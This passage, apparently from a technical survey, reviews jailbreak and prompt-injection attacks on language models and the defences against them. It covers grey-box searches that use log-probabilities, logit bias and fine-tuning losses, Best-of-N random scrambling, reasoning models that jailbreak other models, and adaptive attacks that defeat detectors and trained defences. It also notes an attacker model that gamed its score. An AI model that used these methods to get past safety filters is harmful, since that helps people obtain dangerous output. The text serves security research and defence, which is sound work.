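Both defences remain standard baselines. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its attack against a GPT-2 filter and against SmoothLLM with six copies of each prompt. It sets the filter's threshold so that no undisguised harmful request triggers it, and describes this as zero false positives on natural requests. When Jain and colleagues set a threshold by the same rule, their filter blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, so a deployed filter would probably have to be more lenient than one set this way.

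Many attacks now aim for fluent text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024, revised 2025) notes that filters have in effect made low perplexity a requirement for attacks. It also objects to measuring perplexity with a language model, because results from different models cannot be compared. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that plants malicious text in an AI agent's long-term memory. A strict perplexity threshold suppressed some older attacks but could not stop MemPoison's more natural-looking text without a noticeable loss of usefulness.

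The broadest recent test of SmoothLLM is in *SoK*, a survey by Hong, Wu and colleagues. They ran 16 query-only attacks, including PAIR and TAP, directly against the defended system. On six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, SmoothLLM lowered the average success rate only from 26.5% to 22.8%. None of these attacks uses gradients, so the result mainly reflects attacks that SmoothLLM was not designed to stop. On five open models, the tests added GCG and three other attacks that need inside access, and the average fell from 37.9% to 30.5%. SmoothLLM was also the slowest of the nine defences, at 104 seconds per run.

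Random changes to a prompt can break an attack that depends on exact characters, but they can also get a refused request answered. On the hosted models, SmoothLLM turned a safe reply into a harmful one in 6.7% of cases. Jain and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2023 when they split words into unusual tokens to disrupt GCG. Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%. They suspected that safety training had taught models to refuse normally written requests but not oddly written ones.

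## Log-probabilities and classifier scores: what numerical outputs reveal

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps. Choosing the best swap requires only the model's probabilities, so an attacker can do it without the weights if a closed service returns those probabilities. Much of the jailbreak literature uses "grey-box" for attackers who see log-probabilities or a classifier's confidence.

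### Why a score makes the search easier

Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot for both the ending and the murderer. A new version of the detector, which still blocks anything above 0.5, gives this message z = 3, or a score of 0.95. The reader has a list of 20 harmless words, such as "essay" and "review", and the chat box has room for five of them. Five of the words lower z by 0.7 each, and the rest don't change it.

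| Helpful words in the message | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Blocked |
| 1 | 0.91 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.83 | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.71 | Blocked |
| 4 | 0.55 | Blocked |
| 5 | 0.38 | Allowed |

An attacker who sees scores can add one candidate word at a time to the message, keeping it if the score falls and replacing it if not. This finds all five helpful words among the 20 candidates in at most 21 queries, including one for the original message. An attacker who sees only decisions gets the same answer for four helpful words as for none, and so has to guess all five at once. There are 15,504 ways to choose five words from 20, so finding the right set takes about 7,750 guesses on average.

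The first reader's method is a simple hill-climb. Searches on language models usually work this way, testing changes to whole tokens, whereas many attacks on image classifiers estimate a gradient. In a real model, the effect of one token depends on the others, so a search can get stuck.

### A moderation service that returned its scores

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to detect harmful text. For each category of harm, the service returned a score between 0 and 1 and a flag that showed whether the score exceeded an unpublished threshold. The researchers did not need the thresholds because they searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of the scores. They had no copy of the classifier and used no surrogate.

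The search tries one random token at each position in the suffix, picks the position where the loss fell most, and then tries many more tokens there. On Vicuna, it outperformed the original GCG by about 30% for the same number of queries, without using gradients.

The test set contained 574 harmful texts, and the moderation service let 34% of them through with no suffix. Hayase and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 20 texts and tested it on the other 554. With a 20-token suffix, the service failed to flag 99.2% of them. The search took 2,000 requests of up to 32 texts each, or up to 64,000 texts in total. A five-token suffix reached 94.8% but took 40,000 requests to find. The service was free, so the attacker's main constraint was the rate limit.

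Identical inputs did not always get identical scores. When the researchers submitted one text 1,000 times, its highest category score averaged 0.02 and typically varied by 0.0004. They judged this variation too small to disturb the search.

A jailbreak that gets past a detector can still fail, because the model behind it may refuse. The suffixes were also mostly random-looking tokens, which Hayase and colleagues expected a perplexity filter to catch. But one search produced a suffix that worked on almost any text, so an attacker with many texts would rarely need to search again. The 2025 re-test of twelve published defences also gave attackers the detectors' confidence scores.

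The same team used log-probabilities to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output exact harmful strings, which is harder than getting it to comply in its own words. They used a small open model to select promising prompts, then ranked those prompts by OpenAI's log-probabilities. The attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. About 28% needed no search, because the opening prompt repeated the string and the model continued the repetition. When the team started from random tokens instead, the attack produced only two of 20 strings, so the log-probabilities were of little use without a good starting point.

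Querying the target model worked much better than transfer alone. In a test on open models, suffixes that GCG had optimised on a larger Vicuna never made a smaller one output the exact target string. The attack by Hayase and colleagues, which used the same larger model as a helper along with scores from the smaller one, succeeded 38.8% of the time.

### Random search on log-probabilities

An attacker can succeed using the log-probability of a single token. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, put each request into a handwritten template, sometimes adapted to the target model, and added a suffix. They made random changes to the suffix to raise the log-probability that the response would begin with a chosen token, such as "Sure", and restarted the search if necessary. GPT-4 judged the attack successful for every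 request on models including Vicuna, three sizes of Llama 2 and Nemotron-4-340B.

The attack combines a template, a search and restarts, so its success rate alone does not show how much the log-probabilities contributed. The perfect score also depends on the benchmark. Nurlanov and colleagues list published success rates for the same method on a different benchmark: 82% for Llama 2 and 95% for Llama 3.

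RAILS, their own search, starts from random tokens and uses no template. It also changes the loss, because GCG's loss can fall without bringing a jailbreak any closer. In the earlier example of a three-token opening, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss was 3.22. A swap that raises the last two to 0.9 and 0.95 cuts the loss to 2.46, but the first token still has a probability of only 0.1, so the model will probably begin with a different word and never reach the other two. RAILS adds a loss that applies a large fixed penalty to every token after the first mismatch. Raising the probabilities of the later tokens doesn't lower this loss until the first token is the model's top choice.

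Because a model may give the whole opening and still refuse, RAILS records every prompt it tries. At the end of the search it picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from randomly chosen rounds, and uses a classifier to check the model's full replies to them. It then uses the successful prompts in the final attack.

This last step made the biggest difference. On Llama 2, with one final attempt per goal, adding the new loss and the selection step raised the success rate from 42% for the basic search to 78%. Removing the new loss from the complete method, which allows several final attempts, lowered the success rate only from 80% to 77%. Reading the replies was a better way to tell which prompts had worked than using the log-probabilities, though these had brought the search close to a jailbreak.

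RAILS also did better than GCG against a perplexity filter. With a threshold that blocked 5% of real users' prompts, RAILS succeeded on 38% of goals on Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG. But its first success on Llama 2 took an average of 173 rounds of 1,024 candidates each, or about 177,000 scored prompts. On Vicuna, it took about 12,000. An attacker can easily run that many queries on an open model but may not be able to on a hosted one.

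### Recovering a hidden score

A service can reveal scores even if it doesn't include them in its output. Many services have offered a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picks its next token. Developers use it to make certain words more or less likely.

Until March 2024, OpenAI's logit bias also affected which log-probabilities users could see. The service returned only the five most likely tokens, but a user could add a bias b to any other token, push it into the top five and read its inflated probability q. Hayase and colleagues recovered the true probability with

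p = q / [eᵇ(1 − q) + q].

If a bias of 5 raises a token's probability to 0.60, for example, its true probability is about 0.01.

A logit bias can reveal a hidden value even when the service returns only text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed this with binary search. Suppose a model always picks its most likely token, which is "no", and the logit of "yes" is 7.3 lower. The user knows only that this gap is between 0 and 40. They add 20 to the logit of "yes" and the model answers "yes", so the gap is below 20. With 10 the answer is again "yes", with 5 it is "no", and with 7.5 it is "yes". After these four queries, the user knows that the gap is between 5 and 7.5.

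Each answer halves the range. Narrowing a range of 40 to a width of 0.01 takes

log₂(40 / 0.01) = log₂(4,000) ≈ 12

answers. A gap of 7.3 means that "no" is e^7.3, or about 1,480, times as likely as "yes". An attacker who only wants to know whether one prompt beats another needs even less, because a single answer shows whether the gap is above or below a chosen value.

Carlini and colleagues also found faster methods that adjust many tokens at once. With a logit bias and the top five log-probabilities, a user needed a quarter of a query per logit. Without log-probabilities, their best method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many.

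"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers used logits to copy part of a model. A language model computes its logits, perhaps 100,000 of them, by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix. The logits can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the short list has entries. By collecting logits for many prompts, the researchers worked out the length of that list for five OpenAI models. For under $20, and with OpenAI's permission, they also recovered the matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, up to a transformation they could not determine. They saw no immediate practical consequences.

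### Losses from a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples. The service reports a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the desired outputs. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used these losses to attack Google's Gemini models. They submitted candidate prompts as training examples, each paired with the output they wanted, and set the learning rate so low that training left the model practically unchanged. They then ranked the candidates by their reported losses.

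Google's service shuffled the examples, so the researchers could only approximately match each loss to its candidate. Each loss also included an unknown amount that depended on the prompt. The candidate with the lowest reported loss was often not the best, but it was usually better than a random choice.

Labunets and colleagues tested the method on 40 prompt injections from a public benchmark, adding optimised tokens before and after each injected instruction. They also ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses:

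| What guided the search | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original injection) | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Random numbers helped because the search tested a prompt in each of 45 rounds and counted the best result for each injection. Using the real losses added about 21 points to the gain from random numbers on both models. This comparison isolates the value of a score unusually well. Comparing only the first and last rows would overstate the gain from the losses by a factor of almost two.

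The researchers could not detect this advantage on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where prompts from both searches succeeded more than 80% of the time. They suggest that this newer model may follow instructions more readily, including injected ones.

Each attack took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which lasted about 15 hours in total for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

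### What providers changed and what they still return

OpenAI removed the most direct source of scores around September 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for user-supplied text. Attackers switched to using the logit bias, but in March 2024 OpenAI stopped it from affecting the list of log-probabilities. Hayase and colleagues noted that binary search still worked two months later but cost much more. Google also changed its service after Carlini and colleagues reported their attack.

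In April 2025, after a report from Labunets and colleagues, Google raised the minimum learning rate for fine-tuning Gemini. It also required batches of at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a loss to one input. OpenAI had raised its minimum learning rate around January, for reasons the researchers did not know.

By 2026, the numerical outputs available to users depended on the model. Microsoft says that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, do not support the log-probabilities or logit bias settings. OpenAI warns in its reference page *Create chat completion* that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer got log-probabilities from these models by switching off reasoning, but lost them when requesting output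 in a fixed format. A user in another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, confirmed that a request for the top 20 log-probabilities worked with GPT-4.1 nano.

Even when a service returns log-probabilities for a short list of the most likely tokens, an attacker learns little about tokens outside that list. A prompt template that makes the wanted token fairly likely can bring it onto the list, so Labunets and colleagues probably overgeneralize when they consider such lists too short to guide a search effectively.

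OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free, rate-limited moderation service that returns a flag and a score for each category. Hayase and colleagues attacked an earlier model, so their success rates may not apply to this one, but the kind of feedback they used is still available. A company that uses the service can hide the scores from its own customers, but an attacker who guesses which detector the company uses can query that detector directly.

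### What honest users lose

Developers use these numbers to decide when to trust a model. The developer in the January thread wanted log-probabilities as a simple measure of confidence in classification labels. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another developer who had lost access to log-probabilities asked for a different way to score confidence. OpenAI similarly suggests using moderation results to filter content or send requests for review. A developer who received only flags, without scores, could not set a stricter or looser threshold.

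Hiding a model's scores also makes it harder to check whether its confidence is justified. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, studied how well users can test calibration when they learn only whether the hidden probability for each question is above one chosen threshold.

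The researchers proved that, with hidden probabilities, the squared error of their calibration-error estimate shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/5), where N is the number of questions. The corresponding rate with visible probabilities is N^(−2/3), and their simulations matched both rates. At these rates, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions with hidden probabilities and 32 times as many with visible ones.

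Correcting the model's confidence was much easier. Plaud and colleagues fitted a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. On four open models with artificially hidden scores, the yes-or-no method achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access. But the method relied on a logit bias to get its answers, so a provider that removes that setting to stop binary search also removes this substitute for the missing probabilities.

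Carlini and colleagues suggested several less drastic restrictions. A provider could replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of its uses, or refuse to combine it with log-probabilities in one request. It could also add noise to the logits, but this might make the model less useful. Labunets and colleagues object to limits on fine-tuning for a similar reason, since low learning rates often make training more stable.

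### What withholding scores does not stop

If a provider removes both log-probabilities and the logit bias but the service still picks tokens at random, a user can estimate a token's probability by repeating a prompt and counting how often the token appears. In the example above, "yes" would appear about once in 1,500 replies, so even a rough estimate would take thousands of queries instead of 12. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings that control how the model picks tokens could also leak logits, and they doubt that providers can hide logits completely in the long run.

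Other attacks do not need the target's scores. PAIR and TAP work from written replies, and RAILS prompts can transfer from open models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also jailbroke models that returned no log-probabilities, either by reusing prompts developed on other models or by using prefilling, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. With prefilling, the attacker can write "Sure" themselves instead of searching for a suffix that makes it likely.

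## Best-of-N: repeated attempts without feedback

SmoothLLM's random typos sometimes led a model to answer a request it had refused. Best-of-N, an attack published in 2024, exploits this effect deliberately. The attacker changes a request at random and sends it. If the model refuses, the attacker makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, without using anything learned from the refusal. A person or a judge model reads the replies only to know when to stop.

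The text version of the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) scrambles letters within words, capitalises letters at random and replaces a few characters. A user of the library's chatbot might send “HoW dEos tHe noEvl emd?”, which the model can still understand. The attack needs no surrogate, scores or attacker model.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt works with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

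1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so it depends almost entirely on the product pN. The chance is about 63% when pN is 1, as with 100 attempts at p = 0.01, and about 95% when pN is 3, as with 3,000 attempts at p = 0.001. If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

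### Results from 2024 to 2026

Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers removed false positives by reading every reply it flagged. Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro with its optional safety filter switched off. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

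A hundred attempts per request were enough to reach a success rate of 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The method also worked with pictures of text in random fonts and colours (56% on GPT-4o after 7,200 attempts) and with spoken requests at random speeds and pitches.

Models sample their tokens at random, so repetition alone might explain these results. To check, the researchers sent each request 500 times unchanged. Altered requests succeeded 22 times as often as unchanged ones on GPT-4o and 3.5 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the researchers sent successful text prompts again, only about 30% of the replies were harmful. They also found no pattern that separated successful prompts from failed ones.

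*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the text attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, using the same number of HarmBench requests. Within 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 93% of the requests according to one automatic judge and 89% according to another.

The best evidence on leading models of 2026 comes from a related test without feedback. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as fictional framings and text encodings, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and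 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for those models.

An experienced attacker needed far fewer tries than random selection did. Of 500 combinations the attacker put together by hand, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations. The attacker still found no universal jailbreak for the other two models.

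### Why success rises more slowly across many goals

The formula describes a single goal. A benchmark contains many, and some are much harder than others. Take four goals with chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt, which average 2.8%:

| Attempts per goal | Average success on the four goals | If every goal had a 2.8% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | 43% | 94% |
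| 1,000 | 68% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 100% |

The easy goals succeed within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones. Published results for prompt injection follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

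After N attempts, the goals that the attack has not achieved are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Suppose 40% of goals have p below 0.01, 20% below 0.001 and 10% below 0.0001. The attack then fails on roughly 40% of goals after 100 attempts, 20% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failure rate. This is a power law, with the failure rate proportional to N^(−b) and b about 0.3 here.

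*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, failures follow a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). In the data from Hughes and colleagues, which the paper used to check this explanation, failures on each request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Llama 3 8B showed no power law across requests because every request eventually worked on it, leaving no hard ones to slow the decline. Yet when *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the attack on that model, only 3.4% of 795,000 altered prompts succeeded.

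Hughes and colleagues had fitted the curve

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

whose left side is close to the failure rate when success is high. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the success rates of their longest runs with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Feng and colleagues needed only 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method that took each goal's measured rate at face value was off by 12 points, because it treated a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible.

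A power law may still be the wrong curve when N is very large. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 attempts per request in some runs, and argues that the exponent rises slowly with N. If so, forecasts with a fixed exponent understate what a persistent attacker can do. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider cannot do, but random character changes gave results of the same form.

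### More tries, better feedback or a stronger attacker

An attacker with a larger budget can make more attempts, make better use of the target's replies, or use a stronger model to write the prompts. Best-of-N uses its whole budget on repeated attempts, while PAIR's parallel streams divide theirs between new starts and revisions based on the target's replies.

Tests of Claude models by Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compare attacks with and without feedback on the same 7,826 harmful requests. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models called it harmful:

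| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP, with feedback | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt. Even if every success against Opus 4.8 had been on a different request, the six disguises together would have succeeded on only 1% of requests. But feedback may not explain all of TAP's lead, because TAP also sends several prompts per request. Just over half of its successes against each Fable model came at the first step, before it had any refusals to use as feedback. On Fable 5.1, a single well-written prompt did almost as well as the whole search. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the Fable 5.1 figures are not strictly comparable with those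 for the older models.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of better prompt writing more cleanly, using the same goals and judge to test random typos and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to write jailbreaks. They counted each Jailbreak-R1 prompt as an independent attempt. On GPT-4.1-mini, Jailbreak-R1 reached a 93% success rate within 50 attempts, about the rate that random typos reached in 1,000, so it needed about 95% fewer queries.

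In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's general ability affects its performance as an attacker and as a target. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing harmful tasks, then used them to run PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 29 targets. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 goals. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score.

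Against a particular target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. The researchers converted each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's to get the gap δ. Their typical curve for the success rate r of the best of the four attacks was

ln(r / (1 − r)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target are equally able, δ is 0 and the success rate r is 31%. An attacker that scores 62%, like the strongest in the study, would succeed about 60% of the time against a target that scores 45%, but only 9% of the time against one that scores 80%. If this trend continues, human attackers will become less effective as models improve. Each stronger open model will also increase the risk to systems that companies have already deployed.

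An exam score only roughly indicates how well a model attacks or resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam than on the science and engineering parts, which may mean that persuasive skill matters more than technical knowledge. Specialised training can also outweigh size. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later revised) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models.

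### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models a goal and general instructions, then had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The attackers were capable writers that could plan in private and use each reply as feedback. The targets also had the earlier turns in context, so an attacker could begin harmlessly and escalate. Three judge models scored replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5, for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as success.

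The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of goals (68 of 70) that reached the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If the pairings were independent, a 9% chance of success in each would produce that figure. The results for individual targets are more informative, although each still pools four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply on 90% of goals, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86% (two goals). When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target exceeded 4.3%.

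Success also varied widely by attacker. Across all targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of goals and Grok 3 Mini on 87%, but Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop once they had a harmful answer, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

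### Why a success rate needs a query budget

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, random typos at first succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The typos were ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal on Vicuna in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was 32 points ahead of one that hides the request in nested science fiction. The rewriting attack fell 50 points behind when both were allowed five replies per goal, but the researchers had also cut it from five separate searches to one.

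A model that refuses a request once may comply when the request is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, which refused all of them on the first try. After 100 tries each, a judge model found a harmful reply to half of the requests. A cruder check, which counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, gave all 50 requests as successes, including some with incoherent or unrelated replies.

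An attack that fails in every test may still succeed with more attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% confidence upper limit on the per-attempt success rate p is about 3/n. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper limit of about 1.5% if the attempts were independent. In a graphical interface, the attack success rate against the same model without extra safeguards was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

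Developers also have to consider the total number of attempts by all attackers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such failures. A million attacks of the same quality would produce about 500 successes. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. At that rate, 18 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Rate limits and bans can keep one person from making thousands of attempts, but they do not change p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

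A developer cannot test a model with as many queries as the public will send it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful reply, and tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. They could use that trend to predict failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

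## Twelve published defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks, or with a general search such as GCG that is not adapted to the defence. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested twelve published defences with attacks they chose and tuned for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

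Two of the tests covered jailbreaks and used HarmBench. The other ten covered prompt injection, and eight of those used AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates a workplace in which an AI assistant reads emails, calendars and chat messages and acts through tools. Each of the 80 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as sending an email to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task.

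### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the pool of candidates, or the method that writes them, and start again.

GCG and PAIR both fit this description. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of the loop:

- **Gradients.** They ran GCG against one defence only, because they consider gradient methods for text still unreliable.
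- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes a candidate, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on the same test item, training adjusts the model's weights to favour what worked best. PAIR's attacker model never changes, but this one gets better at beating a particular defence.
- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight variations on earlier attempts at a time. A critic model comments on each result and grades it from 1 to 10. A database keeps good attempts of different lengths and styles, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. Each scenario allows up to 800 queries.
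- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The search attack covered seven of the defences on four models, one of which, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a defence. The table gives the share of scenarios on which the search succeeded:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
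|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% | 84% |

A fixed test can make a model look safer than it is. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of scenarios.

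### Instructions added to the prompt

Spotlighting adds markers to the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the best case, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting, while the search succeeded 99% of the time against the same system.

The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is, because it was measured on Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3, the fixed attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time. The two prompting defences made almost no difference to the search's success rate on three of the four models. On GPT-5 Mini, the rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting, but results varied a lot between runs, so luck may explain part of the drop.

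The third prompting defence, RPO, targets jailbreaks. Its developers used gradients to find a piece of text that, once added to the prompt, makes the model refuse known attacks. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it on 98% of HarmBench requests and GCG, which uses gradients, on 96%, so gradient access gave the attacker no advantage here.

### Training on known attacks

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train the model itself to separate instructions from data. StruQ reserves special markers for untrusted text, removes any copies an attacker has typed, and trains the model to ignore instructions between the markers. According to Pandya and colleagues, this stopped nearly all handwritten injections but only about 40% of those made with GCG. SecAlign (2024) instead shows the model two answers to each injected text, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection,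 and trains it to prefer the first. GCG hardly ever succeeded against the resulting model.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign had taught large models to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it came from the user, because the injections in its training data always came at the end. On AgentDojo, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way completed only 6.2% of harmless tasks. The researchers moved about half of the injections to the beginning and used the model's own answers as training examples. Their new model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and 1.9% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it.

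The search by Nasr and colleagues then succeeded against this model on 96% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the Llama model it came from. Training raised the median number of queries in a successful attack from 14 to 37.

The other two defences that train the model, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, did no better. An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case, mostly with text made to look like instructions from the system. It also succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text.

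The reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes found ways to raise its score without beating the defence. Against StruQ, it had to make the model output a chosen phrase, and it learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Pandya and colleagues had already broken SecAlign with gradient access. Their attack searches for tokens that concentrate the model's attention on the injected instruction. Attention is an internal measure of how much each token influences the output. The attack succeeded 57% of the time on one SecAlign model and 75% on another. GCG had failed earlier because it was a weak attack, which was also often why gradient attacks failed on image classifiers with masked gradients.

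### Trained detectors

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary detector from Google. After each attempt, the search received the detector's decision and its confidence score, which a deployed detector might not reveal.

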